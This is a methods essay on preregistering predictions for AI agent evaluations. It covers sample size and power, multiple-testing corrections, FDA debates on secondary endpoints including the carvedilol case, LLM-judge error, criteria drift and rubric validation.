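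According to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), the team publicly predicted how its next, much larger model would score on Paloma, a standard benchmark, after pretraining. Such a forecast becomes easier as the run goes on, because the early part of the loss curve suggests where the rest will go, so the registration should state how far training had got. Teams also change their training setup during a run. Dial's chart of the run in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (2026), for example, marks an update to the mix of training data. If a team didn't plan such a change from the start, readers need a registered rule for deciding whether the prediction still applies.

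### Predictions with several conditions

The developers may want to claim more than a rise in completion. Suppose they predict that the tool will raise completion, lower the cost per task and reduce the number of mistakes a person has to repair, and that they will call the hypothesis supported only if all three tests pass. This conjunction is harder to satisfy than a single prediction. If any one of the three claims is false, its test has at most a 5% chance of passing, so the chance of a false success overall is also at most 5%, and they don't need to correct for running three tests.

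Requiring all three tests to pass increases the chance of missing a real success. If the tool really does all three things, each test has 80% power and the results are independent, all three will pass only 0.8³, or 51%, of the time. Raising that to 80% requires about 93% power for each test, which for task completion means about 210 runs in each arm instead of 137. Related measures tend to pass and fail together, so the true figure will usually be somewhat higher than 51%.

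When a conjunction fails, the overall verdict gives little indication of why. The tool might be useless, or it might have raised completion by 20 points while the cost saving narrowly missed significance. The developers should therefore register a result for each condition alongside the overall verdict, and leave out any condition they could do without. They also need to write "and" or "or" explicitly. A prediction that the tool "improves completion, cost and repairs" sounds like a conjunction, but if only one of the three improves, somebody may read it as a list of possible benefits and count that one as enough.

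Developers face the same choice when they test several prompts. If they predict the average improvement, a strong result on one prompt can make up for a weak one on another. Predicting an improvement even on the worst prompt, one of the summaries Vaccaro suggests, registers a conjunction, which fails if any prompt shows no improvement.

### Scoring a prediction by degrees

All these forms end in a pass or a failure. Smith, Zheng and Gelman argue in *Prediction scoring of data-driven discoveries for reproducible research* that a pass-or-fail result can hide important differences. In their example, a pilot study and the main experiment follow two slightly different curves. A researcher who fits a straight line to the pilot data predicts a significant slope in the experiment and finds one (p is about 0.001). The prediction counts as correct even though the underlying relationship has changed.

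They propose a continuous score. Researchers fit a model to part of the pilot data and measure its average error on the part they left out, repeating this until every part has been left out once. They then measure the same fitted models' error on the new data and compare it with the error on the pilot data. In the simplest version, the score is the error on the new data minus the error on the pilot data. Researchers need this comparison because a poor model predicts both datasets badly, and they want only the extra error that comes from a difference between the two studies. A score near zero means that, as far as this model can detect, the new data resemble the pilot data.

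The developers could use such a score to check whether a pattern from their pilot, such as completion falling with task length, holds on new tasks. The score would be more informative than a yes or no, but they would still have to register a cut-off if they wanted to use it to decide whether the pattern held. Replying to critics who associate preregistration with significance tests, Vaccaro similarly argues that researchers can register an estimate, a measure of error or a threshold for a forecast just as well as a p-value.

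### How many runs the study needs

For the invented study, a one-sided test of direction is a sensible choice. The usual approximation for the number of runs in each arm is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the completion rate without the tool, and p₂ is the rate with it. The value of z₁ is 1.645 for a one-sided test at 5%, and z₂ is 0.842 for 80% power. With rates of 0.40 and 0.55, the formula gives 6.18 × 0.4875 ÷ 0.0225, or about 134. Slightly different versions give 136 or 137, and the developers register 137.

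If they can do only 60 runs in each arm, the power drops to 50%. With 60 runs, the observed rise must be about 15 points to pass, and if the true rise is 15 points, the observed one will fall below that half the time. Studies this small that do pass will also overestimate the effect on average, with an observed rise of about 22 points when the tool adds only 15.

The figure of 137 depends on the developers' guess that the tool adds 15 points. If it adds 10, the same study has about a 50% chance of detecting the improvement, and they would need about 305 runs in each arm to reach 80%. Developers tend to be optimistic about their own tools, so planning for the smallest improvement that would make the tool worth keeping is safer.

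### Why repeated runs of one task are not independent

The formula assumes that each run is independent of the others. Repeated runs of the same task are not independent, because an agent that has completed a task once will probably complete it again, so the later runs add much less information than the first. The developers could get 140 runs in each arm by running 10 tasks 14 times each, which would save them from writing another 127 tasks, but they would learn much less than they would from 140 different tasks. If they ran a single task 140 times, they would learn almost nothing about how the agent performs on other tasks.

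This matters more if the tool's effect varies between tasks. Suppose the effect averages zero over tasks of this kind, with a standard deviation of 30 points, so the tool helps on some tasks and hurts on others. Suppose also that differences in task difficulty account for half of the variation in outcomes. If the developers treat their 140 runs as independent, their 5% test will pass about 18% of the time, because a sample of 10 tasks can easily include too many that suit the tool. Running each task 100 times would not fix this, because the same 10 tasks would still be in the sample.

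If the tool makes no difference to any task, repetition doesn't cause this problem. Both arms use the same tasks, so differences in difficulty cancel out, and under the same assumptions the test passes only about 1% of the time. The developers can't know in advance which case applies.

They can deal with this by using more tasks and fewer repeats. With 137 different tasks, each run once in each arm, the calculation above holds and is slightly conservative, because it ignores the benefit of running the same tasks in both arms. If they can't find that many tasks, they should average the runs for each task, compare the two arms task by task, and base the sample size on the number of tasks.

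### A rule with three verdicts

If the test fails, the tool may not work as predicted, or the study may have been too small to tell. A rule with only two verdicts treats these as the same. The developers can separate them by adding a confidence limit, which shows how large a rise is still compatible with the data:

- The prediction is supported if the one-sided test passes at the 5% level.
- It is not supported if the test fails and the one-sided 95% upper limit for the rise is below 15 points.
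- Any other result is inconclusive.

With 137 runs in each arm, the prediction is supported if the observed rise is about 10 points or more, not supported if it is below about 5 points, and inconclusive if it is in between. If completion rises from 40% to 44%, the upper limit is just under 14 points, so the prediction is not supported. With 60 runs in each arm, the upper limit for the same result would be almost 19 points, and the developers would have to call it inconclusive.

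| True effect and size of study | Supported | Inconclusive | Not supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect, 137 runs per arm | 5% | 14% | 81% |
| No effect, 60 runs per arm | 5% | 44% | 51% |
| Rise of 15 points, 137 runs per arm | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| Rise of 15 points, 60 runs per arm | 50% | 45% | 5% |

A verdict of "not supported" rules out the predicted rise of 15 points, but a rise of 10 could still be real. If the tool has no effect, the study would need nearly 1,200 runs in each arm to have an 80% chance of ruling out a rise of more than 5 points. In a very large study, a rise of 5 points could be clearly above zero and clearly below 15. The rule above would count that as supported, because the test passed. Developers who care about the size of the effect could add a fourth verdict, "smaller than predicted".

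The rule should also state what happens after an inconclusive result. Otherwise the developers can keep adding runs until the test passes. They could allow one extension of a fixed size and test at the 2.5% level both times, which keeps the total chance of a false success at or below 5% but reduces the power of the first test.

With these decisions made, "the tool helps" becomes something the developers can register:

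| Field | Entry in the invented registration |
|---|---|
| Primary prediction | The tool raises the share of tasks the agent completes (expected rise: from 40% to 55%) |
| Model | One dated version, named in full, with both arms run in random order during the same week |
| Prompts | Full text of both attached, identical except for the tool's instructions |
| Decoding settings | Temperature 1.0 and the supplier's defaults for everything else |
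| Inference budget | 50 steps and 30 minutes per run in both arms |
| Retries | None, unless the supplier's server fails before the agent's first step |
| Refusals, crashes and garbled output | Count as not completed |
| Items | 137 new tasks in an attached file, each run once per arm |
| Scoring | Attached rubric and named judge |
| Test and threshold | One-sided comparison of two proportions, 5% level |
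| Verdict | The three-way rule above, with no extension |
| Pilot history | 12 prompts and two models tried on 30 other tasks, none of them reused |

### Asking other people to predict the result

The registration records what the developers expect, but readers may expect something else, and how much a result should change their minds depends partly on what they expected. The Forecasting Research Institute collected outsiders' predictions for a randomised trial by Active Site, a non-profit that tested whether language models help novices with laboratory work in biology. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results were in. The median forecaster expected 12% of the novices with only internet access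 to complete three core tasks, and 27% of those who could also use language models. The trial found no significant benefit from language models, with success rates of 6.6% without them and 5.2% with them.

The survey shows that most of the forecasters had expected a sizeable benefit, so a critic can't claim afterwards that everyone knew a chatbot can't teach someone to handle cells. The null result surprised them much more than it changed their view of the wider danger. When 65 of the 77 answered again three months later, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When the researchers asked about an imagined later trial in which 25% succeeded with language models and 5% without, the median rose to 0.7%. The forecasters therefore treated the trial as relevant to the risk, but as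 only one factor.

The survey also shows why researchers have to specify the quantity they are predicting. Parry and colleagues rank the superforecasters as the most accurate group because their median forecasts of 8% and 16% were much closer to the results than the virologists' 30% and 40%. But the virologists were closer on how much language models would raise the success rate in relative terms. Their medians imply an increase of only a third, while the superforecasters' medians imply that the rate would double. (This comparison is rough, because the ratio of two medians can differ from the median of the individual ratios.) The developers of the invented tool could ask ten colleagues from outside the team to forecast the rise in completion and write down what they would do about each verdict. If all ten would keep the tool whatever happened, the study may not be worth running.

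*Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, by Alan Chan of the AI governance research organisation GovAI, proposes using forecasts like these to test developers. In a prediction evaluation, a developer receives the results of one set of evaluations and predicts how the model will do on another. A regulator could build the new set from a wider range of inputs, describe it to the developer, and supervise the developer so that it can't run the set before making its predictions. The developer predicts, yes or no, whether the model will succeed on each item, and the regulator compares the predictions with the results. A developer that can't predict the results of further tests probably can't predict how the model will behave with real users either, so the regulator might require more testing before release.

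In Chan's example, accuracy near 50% is evidence of poor understanding. That works if the model succeeds on about half of the items. If it fails on nine in ten, someone who always predicts failure will be right 90% of the time without understanding the model. Chan offers a better standard elsewhere in the proposal, comparing the developer's predictions with those of people who know only basic facts such as the model's size and training compute.

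Chan also argues that the direction of an error matters, because underestimating what a model can do may lead to a harmful release. A team that trains a model is usually pleased by a result like Marin's, where the model turns out better than predicted, but a regulator checking whether the team can anticipate dangerous abilities has more reason to worry about that error than about an overestimate. If the regulator penalises underestimates more heavily, however, developers can protect themselves by predicting that every model will be highly capable. Chan suggests grading the reasoning behind each prediction, or penalising developers who repeatedly overestimate.

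Chan isn't certain that predicting evaluation results is worth the effort. A developer who doubts its evaluations could run more of them instead, and if nobody can predict the results well, prediction scores won't distinguish careful developers from careless ones. He recommends that developers first try it internally, where little depends on the score and they can vary how much time and information the forecasters get.

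## Choosing secondary metrics and limiting what they may show

In the invented registration, the developers predict only that the tool raises task completion. Their logs will hold much more, including the cost, duration and number of steps of all 274 runs. The developers can use some of this data as secondary metrics, and what they should register about each metric depends on how they plan to use it.

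### What a secondary metric is for

A secondary metric can help explain the primary result. Suppose the developers expect the tool to help because the agent will spend fewer steps searching for files. They can count search steps in both arms and register that they will drop this explanation if completion rises but search steps don't fall. They should also register a plan to count steps in every run, whether or not the agent completes the task. If they count only completed tasks, and the tool lets the agent finish longer ones, the average may rise even though the agent searches less on each task.

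Some secondary metrics check that the study worked as intended. For example, if developers give an agent a tool and it never uses it, the study can't show whether using the tool helps, although it still shows the effect of making the tool available. The developers need to register which of these two effects they are claiming to measure, the lowest rate of use they will accept, and what they will do if the rate is lower. If a low rate would stop them from interpreting the primary result, the check is a validity gate, and they have to run it before they interpret that result.

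Failing to find a statistically significant increase in side effects is weak reassurance. The agent may complete more tasks with the tool but also delete files it shouldn't touch, and a study sized for task completion will easily miss rare accidents. If the agent deletes nothing in 137 runs, the true rate of deletions could still be as high as 2.2% (the one-sided 95% upper limit). The developers should therefore register the highest rate they would tolerate and compare the upper limit with it. If they would tolerate 3%, a single deletion in 137 runs would put the upper limit too high, at about 3.4%. They should also be wary of correcting for the number of side effects they check, because a correction that reduces false alarms also makes real harms easier to miss.

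Developers can also check whether a result is robust by repeating the primary analysis in a different way. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents use more tokens, the units of text that suppliers charge for, when they review badly structured code. Three language models each reviewed and fixed 465 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a piece of software. The researchers compared token use with CodeHealth, a score from 1 to 10 for how easy code is to maintain. (Borg works at CodeScene, the company behind the score.) For a change of a given size, each extra point of CodeHealth was associated with 6.1%, 4.8% and 3.5% fewer tokens in the three models. All three 95% intervals excluded zero, so the registered primary prediction held.

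Some review sessions ran out of control until an automatic limit stopped them. The researchers had registered that they would keep these sessions in the primary analysis, because runaway sessions cost money, and then repeat the analysis without them. For the model Qwen3.6, leaving out the 103 affected pull requests reduced the saving from 4.8% to 2.6% per point, and the interval then included zero. Because the plan fixed which analysis decided the verdict, the researchers couldn't pick the more favorable one, and readers can see that this model's result depends on whether runaway sessions are included.

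A metric that supports a further claim needs the strictest rules. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues also predicted that three faults in code (complex methods, complex conditions and duplicated code) would each raise the cost of the fixing stage. They selected the three from a pilot by a fixed rule, wrote down why each should raise the cost, and registered the test and a correction for testing three predictions at once. The predictions about complex methods and complex conditions held for all three models, but the one about duplicated code held for none. The correlation between duplicated code and cost had an average absolute value of 0.33 in the pilot, but was 0.08, 0.01 and −0.03 for the three models in the main study.

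### Why naming a metric in advance is not enough

Suppose instead that the developers register the names of twenty secondary metrics but not how they will interpret them. If the twenty tests are independent, a useless tool has a 64% chance of at least one false success. The developers could then truthfully write that the tool "significantly reduced retries, a preregistered outcome", even though they had registered only a plan to measure retries, not a plan to base a claim on them. A secondary analysis is confirmatory only if the plan also fixes the test, the threshold and the rule for deciding which results can support a claim.

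A list that only names the metrics is still somewhat useful, because a reader can count them and ask for the results of the other nineteen. But the reader has to think to ask, and a paper's abstract will probably mention only retries.

Drug regulators face the same problem. In *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), the US Food and Drug Administration asks companies that test medicines to specify all primary and secondary outcomes and their analyses in advance, and suggests keeping the secondary list short. It doesn't ask them to correct for exploratory outcomes, because companies generally don't use those to support conclusions.

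### Three ways to limit false claims

Suppose the developers register four further claims: that the tool reduces the cost of a task, the time it takes, the repairs a person has to make and the number of steps. The p-values are 0.004, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.20. Without a correction, the developers would accept the first three claims. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% equally among the four tests, so the cut-off becomes 0.0125 and only the claim about cost passes.

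Holm's method starts with the same cut-off but relaxes it each time a p-value passes. The developers order the p-values from smallest to largest, compare the first with 0.05 ÷ 4, the second with 0.05 ÷ 3, and so on, and stop at the first one that exceeds its cut-off. They accept the claims about cost and time, but stop at repairs because 0.03 is above 0.05 ÷ 2.

The Benjamini-Hochberg method uses more generous cut-offs. The developers compare the smallest p-value with one quarter of 0.05, the next smallest with two quarters, and so on. They then find the largest p-value that meets its cut-off and accept the corresponding claim and all those with smaller p-values, which here gives three accepted claims.

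| Claim | p-value | Holm cut-off | Holm verdict | Benjamini-Hochberg cut-off | Benjamini-Hochberg verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower cost | 0.004 | 0.0125 | Accept | 0.0125 | Accept |
| Less time | 0.015 | 0.0167 | Accept | 0.025 | Accept |
| Fewer repairs | 0.03 | 0.025 | Stop | 0.0375 | Accept |
| Fewer steps | 0.20 | Not tested | Not accepted | 0.05 | Not accepted |

These methods limit different errors. Holm's method keeps the chance of accepting any false claim at or below 5%, however the metrics are related. Suppose the tool improves two of the four metrics and has no effect on the other two. Before the developers accept a false claim, they can have accepted at most the two true ones, so the cut-off at that point is no higher than 0.05 ÷ 2, or 0.025. Each unaffected metric has at most a 2.5% chance of a p-value below that, so the chance that at least one does is at most 5%.

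The Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the false discovery rate, which is the share of accepted claims that are false, averaged over many studies. This is a weaker guarantee than Holm's method gives. With both methods set at 5%, a team that accepts twenty claims in each study can expect up to one of them to be false under Benjamini-Hochberg, but would have at most a 5% chance of making any false claim under Holm's method. The usual proof for Benjamini-Hochberg assumes that the metrics are independent or tend to rise and fall together, which may not be true of metrics that trade off against each other, such as speed and accuracy.

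Under Benjamini-Hochberg, whether one metric passes also depends on the p-values of the others. If the developers had registered only repairs and steps, the p-value of 0.03 would have failed, because its cut-off would have been 0.025. It passes in the list of four because cost and time had low p-values. Adding metrics with high p-values makes it harder for the others to pass. With ten more metrics, all with p-values above 0.20, the developers would accept nothing under either method, since even 0.004 is above 0.05 ÷ 14. They therefore have to register the exact list as well as the method.

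In fixed-sequence testing, the developers test the claims in a registered order, each at the full 5% level, and stop at the first failure. They would normally put the primary prediction first. If completion rises only from 40% to 44%, its p-value is about 0.25, so testing stops and they accept none of the four secondary claims. If the primary test had passed, they would have accepted three secondary claims by testing them in the order listed above, but none if they had tested steps first. The FDA gives the example of a trial in which the first p-value is 0.59 and the second is 0.001. The second result doesn't count, although it would have passed a Bonferroni correction.

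Fixed-sequence testing also keeps the chance of any false claim at or below 5%. To make one, the developers have to reach the first metric that the tool doesn't affect and pass its test by luck, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

The developers can combine these methods, for example by testing completion first and applying Holm's method to the four secondary claims only if completion passes. The 5% limit then covers the primary and secondary claims together. If they apply Holm's method to the secondary claims alone, they will accept two of them even though the primary prediction failed. Medical statisticians argued in the 1990s over whether secondary claims should count when the primary prediction fails.

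### When the primary outcome fails

Robert O'Neill, a statistician at the FDA, argued in 1997 that researchers can validly analyse secondary outcomes only if the primary outcome shows a clear effect. As a cardiologist explains in Sensible Medicine's *Can Data Just Speak for Itself?*, Lemuel Moyé took the same view and compared a trial's allowance for false positives to a glass of liquid. Researchers use some of the liquid on the primary outcome, and if the p-value there is above 0.05, they have none left for the secondary outcomes.

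Davis replied to O'Neill that a secondary result can stand without the primary one if it meets a stricter threshold. According to EMCrit, a website on critical care medicine, he suggested 0.05 ÷ (k + 1), where k is the number of secondary outcomes. With four secondary metrics, the threshold is 0.01, so the developers of the invented tool could claim the lower cost (p = 0.004) even though the primary metric, completion, had failed. This rule raises the overall error rate. If the tool is useless and all five tests are independent, the chance of at least one false claim is about 9%. O'Neill and Moyé wanted a single limit on the error rate across all the tests.

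Lloyd Fisher also allowed exceptions, and he and Moyé disagreed over carvedilol, a heart drug. They introduced the case together in *Carvedilol and the Food and Drug Administration approval process* (Fisher and Moyé, 1999). The drug's makers had tested it for heart failure in four American trials and one in Australia and New Zealand. Three of the American trials measured how much exercise patients could tolerate, and none of the three found a significant improvement.

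The death rate was much lower on carvedilol, however. A paper published in 1996 reported 31 deaths among about 400 patients on placebo (7.8%) and 22 among about 700 on the drug (3.2%), with a p-value below 0.001. According to Sensible Medicine, the researchers had not named overall mortality as a primary or secondary outcome, so the result deserved less attention than those Davis's rule covers. A committee of FDA advisers voted against approval. On 27 February 1997, a second committee with more clinicians voted in favour. *More News on Carvedilol* (1997) suggests that a reanalysis of the American data and the trial in Australia and New Zealand, which enrolled 415 patients, influenced the decision. A later trial confirmed that carvedilol reduces deaths from heart failure.

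The first committee had reason to hesitate. Sensible Medicine describes two other drugs, vesnarinone and amlodipine, that also greatly reduced deaths in a first trial where mortality was not the primary outcome. Larger trials did not confirm either result. We can't use these three cases to estimate how often such surprising results hold up, because people remember the cases for being striking.

Sensible Medicine also presents the carvedilol result as highly likely to have been a false positive because the primary outcome had used up the allowance, but that doesn't follow. Using up the allowance means the researchers can no longer guarantee a 5% error rate across all their claims. It doesn't make any particular claim probably false. A p-value below 0.001 would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for fifty outcomes, and few outcomes matter as much as death. A commenter on the post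 argued that the evidence against a second suspect is no weaker because the police first arrested someone else. This is right if the police had separate reasons to investigate the second suspect, but less convincing if they compared fingerprints with everyone in town and picked the closest match. In the carvedilol trials, nobody could say how many other surprising results would have attracted the same attention, and the finding was based on 53 deaths. The second committee was better placed to judge the finding because it had another trial to consider.

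Advisers relied on outside evidence again in a later carvedilol case. *GSK Coreg adds mortality claim*, an article in the trade publication Pink Sheet, reports that the manufacturer added a mortality claim to the drug's label even though the result had missed its registered threshold of p = 0.004. An FDA committee had decided that other studies of carvedilol and similar drugs supported the claim.

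The FDA's current non-binding guidance, from October 2022, largely follows O'Neill and cites his paper. Companies can formally test secondary outcomes once they have shown an effect on the primary one, and a single error limit should cover both. The European Medicines Agency is stricter and does not allow additional claims based on secondary outcomes, according to *FDA explains how to use secondary endpoints in clinical trials*, a summary of the guidance by the law firm Hogan Lovells.

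The guidance also allows researchers who would care about an outcome whatever happened to the others to make it a primary outcome and give it part of the error allowance, provided they decide this before they see the results. If the developers of the invented tool would keep it for its cost savings alone, they could test completion at the 4% level and cost at the 1% level, and register that either would count as support. This would reduce the chance of detecting the expected rise in completion only slightly, from 80% to about 77%. With a p-value of 0.004 for cost, they could then claim a saving without making an exception to the rules.

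### One correction for 42 tests

Gullstrand Heander and colleagues registered a plan to put every non-confirmatory analysis in their code review study into a single Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which eventually covered 42 tests. Six of these tested two registered secondary outcomes in each of three models. The outcomes were the number of turns the agents took during review and the number of tokens, excluding text the model had already processed. Five of the six results remained significant after correction. The sixth, the token count for Claude Sonnet 5, had a p-value of 0.033 but an adjusted value of 0.053, so the researchers don't treat it as significant.

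If the researchers had corrected the six registered secondary tests as a separate group, all six would have passed under either Holm or Benjamini-Hochberg. In the larger pool, the sixth narrowly failed, and leaving out three checks that found nothing would have brought its adjusted p-value just below 0.05. The researchers gained nothing by being this strict, so there is no reason to suspect manipulation. But the registration hadn't fixed which exploratory tests would join the pool, and the verdict on a registered outcome depended on them. A separate correction for the registered secondary outcomes would have avoided this. The pool also covers only the tests that appear in the paper, and no correction can adjust for analyses that researchers ran but didn't report.

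The most important exploratory analysis in the study found no clear effect. The median file had 2,146 lines in low-scoring code and 128 in high-scoring code. When the researchers adjusted for file size, the savings per point of CodeHealth fell to about 0.9% and 2.3% for two of the models and became a 1.8% increase for the third. None of these differed significantly from zero.

The researchers' explanation is that bad structure produces long files, which cost more to read. This is plausible because the score partly measures length, but they acknowledge that their sample can't separate badly structured files from files that are long for other reasons, such as automatically generated code. The primary prediction is still supported, because the registered analysis adjusted for the size of the change, the programming language and the repository, but not for file size. But a manager who read only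 that verdict might pay to raise the scores without shortening the files, and the study gives no good reason to expect that to save money.

### Labelling every analysis

*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Shalev Merin, 2026) tests whether language models calculate intermediate results internally before they write an answer. It separates planned from unplanned work mainly with labels. Most of the analyses were preregistered, the text marks the others as exploratory, pilot or post hoc, and an appendix gives the status of every analysis.

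The labels are most useful where a test failed. Shalev Merin wanted to test whether a model had calculated a value or only held a mixture of the numbers in the question. The first test, applied at a point where the model was about to write the value, failed to detect the calculation. An exploratory analysis found that even random combinations of the two numbers could be read from the model's internal state with 99% to 100% accuracy, so the correct combination couldn't stand out. Shalev Merin then designed a new test, fixed its rule and threshold, and tried it on fresh problems in two models. It passed in both and gave no false positives in 420 new simulated cases, though a later set of 270 produced one.

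Shalev Merin chose one of those two models as a replacement after seeing that the planned model had solved only 78% of the problems, below the required 80%. This is fairly harmless because the choice depended on whether the model could do the arithmetic, not on how the new test performed. Without the labels and this account, a reader might reasonably suspect that Shalev Merin had kept trying tests and models until something worked.

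Studies labeled "preregistered" can differ in how much work had been done before registration. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues filed their registration on 20 August 2026, a day after their review agents had started work. By then, one model had finished reviewing 241 pull requests and another 84. The researchers report that they had not looked at the token counts, and no pull request had reached the fixing stage, so no complete result existed. The registration wrongly stated that the agents had not yet run on the sample, and they corrected the error about a month later. Their study still deserves more trust than an unregistered one, but readers need these details to judge how much more.

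A label that gives only the date of a decision also doesn't tell readers what the result was allowed to decide. Twenty tests could all be truthfully labelled "preregistered" and still leave the developers free to choose a headline. Shalev Merin deals with this for one step of the method, a ranking of possible combinations, by marking it as descriptive and excluding it from the decision. The developers of the invented tool could do the same for every result by giving both facts in their report:

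| Result | When the developers chose the analysis | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Cost, time, repairs and steps | In the registration | Four further claims, tested with Holm's method if completion passes |
| Search steps | In the registration | The explanation for a rise in completion |
| Deleted files | In the registration | A claim that the rate is below 3%, if the upper limit is |
| Completion scored by a second judge | In the registration | A statement of how far the result depends on the judge, with no change to the verdict |
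| Completion on long tasks | After reading the transcripts | A hypothesis for the next study |

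## Fixing the scoring rubric and testing the judge before the run

The developers in the invented study predict that their agent will complete more tasks, but they will count the outputs that a judge passes. The rubric and the judge are therefore part of the prediction, and the developers have to fix both before the run. They also have to test the judge, because it may apply the same rubric more leniently to one arm than to the other.

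### How judge error can create an effect

Suppose the agent completes 40% of its tasks with or without the tool, and the judge, a language model, recognises 90% of the successes in each case. With the tool, the agent also writes a tidy closing report, which the judge often mistakes for finished work. The judge therefore passes 20% of the failures with the tool, compared with 5% without it.

| Per 100 tasks | Without the tool | With the tool |
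|---|---|---|
| True successes | 40 | 40 |
| Successes the judge passes | 36 | 36 |
| Failures the judge passes | 3 | 12 |
| Score | 39% | 48% |

The useless tool appears to add 9 points. With 137 runs in each arm, the registered test would pass about 45% of the time instead of 5%, and with 1,000 runs in each arm it would pass about 99% of the time. The judge still scores 88.5% of all outputs correctly, so checking its overall accuracy would do little to reveal the problem.

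Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, gives the general formula:

score = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Here p is the true completion rate, sensitivity is the share of successes the judge passes, and specificity is the share of failures it rejects. If sensitivity and specificity are the same in both arms, judge error only shrinks the difference between the arms, multiplying it by sensitivity + specificity − 1. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, a real rise of 15 points would appear as 12.75 points. That shrinkage would lower the invented study's power from 80% to about 69% and double its chance of wrongly ruling out the predicted rise to about 10%.

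When the errors differ between arms, they can also hide a real effect or reverse it. In Schultzberg's example, a change raises the true pass rate from 63% to 65%, but the judge passes 90% of the old system's successes and only 87% of the new one's, so the measured pass rate falls by a quarter of a percentage point.

Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, found a distortion of this kind in real data. Six models answered questions about cities, films and scientists that don't exist, then received different follow-up prompts. An automatic scorer checked answers for unsupported claims. On a balanced sample of 288 answers, its F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) was 0.916, which most researchers would accept. But the scorer wrongly flagged 2.6% of the sound answers under one prompt and 33.3% under another.

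Crayton then compared prompts on 300 matched cases. When the scorer labeled the answers, a prompt expressing confidence in the model's knowledge produced 9.3 points more unsupported claims than a neutral one. When the reference rater labeled them, the difference was 2.3 points, with an interval that included zero. Two other comparisons had the same direction with both. The reference rater was itself a language model, so nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth. The error rates for single prompts are rough, since each rests on only 20 to 38 answers and the differences among them were not statistically significant. The matched comparison is firmer evidence, since the scorer's figure exceeded the rater's by 7.0 points, with an interval from 1.3 to 12.8.

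The developers can lower the risk by hiding from the judge which arm produced each result. If they give the judge only the finished files, a tidy closing report can't affect its scores. They can't always hide the arm completely, because the tool may leave traces in the files.

### Criteria drift

Human graders have a different problem, which *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) calls criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but those criteria change as they grade. The researchers watched nine practitioners use EvalGen, a tool for writing automatic checks on a language model's outputs. In the supplied task, the model had to pick out the named entities in 100 tweets. Two participants began by failing any output that included something other than a proper noun. After reading more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the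 entities be proper nouns.

Five of the nine reinterpreted their criteria in this way, and the same five wanted to add criteria when they saw kinds of bad output they hadn't expected. One participant twice failed an output that seemed acceptable, to stay consistent with earlier grades. Another said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully settle the criteria before grading some outputs. Developers can still freeze a rubric before the study if their graders have already tried it. If they register an untried rubric, the graders will probably reinterpret it during the study. If the graders also start with the arm without the tool and become more lenient as they go, the tool will seem to help even if it doesn't. With a pilot, most of this change in grading happens before the rubric is frozen.

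Later researchers have mostly accepted criteria drift and built on it. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) presents a scoring tool that derives criteria from outputs, and *RubricCraft* (2026) treats EvalGen as its closest precedent. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) asks whether people who change their criteria are learning what they care about or merely fitting the criteria to the outputs they have seen. Its participants tended to add criteria about formatting and readability after seeing some outputs.

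Either could be happening in a pilot, so the developers shouldn't reuse pilot outputs in the study. A rubric revised to suit thirty outputs will seem to work better on those thirty than on new ones. The evidence for drift is limited, because sessions of about an hour with nine people can show that it happens but not how much it would change a study's scores.

### From a draft rubric to a tested judge

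The developers apply a draft rubric to outputs from their 30 pilot tasks, with both arms mixed in random order. When two people disagree about an output, they rewrite the clause that caused the disagreement. They then try the new version on pilot outputs they haven't read yet, and stop revising when a fresh batch requires no changes.

Next, people label a sample from every arm by hand, without knowing which arm each response came from or seeing the judge's verdict. The sample can be split evenly, as in *SciIntBench* (2026), a benchmark of whether language models respect research integrity. Three annotators labelled 1,000 responses, 200 for each of the five ways the benchmark frames its requests. The annotators agreed least on responses to covert requests, both with each other and with the LLM judges, so the rubric itself may be harder to apply there.

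The developers need a random sample to estimate error rates. Crayton's scorer had an F1 of only 0.669 on a second sample that deliberately included many difficult answers. Difficult cases help find faults in a judge, but they don't show how often it will go wrong in the study.

The developers would need about 72 failures in each arm to have an 80% chance of telling a 5% false-pass rate from a 20% one. At a 40% completion rate, that means labelling 120 outputs per arm. The whole study has only 137, so they might as well score everything by hand. An LLM judge saves more work in a study with thousands of outputs.

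With good estimates of the error rates, researchers can also correct the scores. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) does this by solving the formula above for p. In the example with the useless tool, the corrected rate for the second arm is (0.48 − 0.20) ÷ (0.90 − 0.20), or 40%, which is the true rate. The correction needs more labels when the judge is less accurate. When Crayton applied a version of it to another pair of prompts, a difference of 11.3 points became 3.2, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7, which is too wide to be useful. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports that tests corrected with hand labels controlled their false-positive rate on real judge data. Developers who plan to correct their scores should register the method as part of the primary analysis.

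### Checking that the judge follows the rubric

A judge can agree with the hand labels without relying much on the rubric. For instance, it might favor polished outputs, which are usually also correct. One way to test for this is to change the rubric and check whether the verdicts change as they should.

In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) reversed the numbering of rating scales, so that 1 instead of 5 meant "excellent", and left the criteria unchanged. They then converted the reversed scores back to the original scale and compared them with the original scores. Because a judge's scores can vary between identical runs, they also ran the original rubric twice to get a baseline for agreement. Across seven judges and five benchmarks, reversing the scale lowered agreement below this baseline in 34 of 35 cases, and by more than their threshold of 2 points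 in 30. On one set of summaries, GPT-4o-mini gave the same scores 90% of the time when the original rubric was repeated, but only 65% of the time when the scale was reversed.

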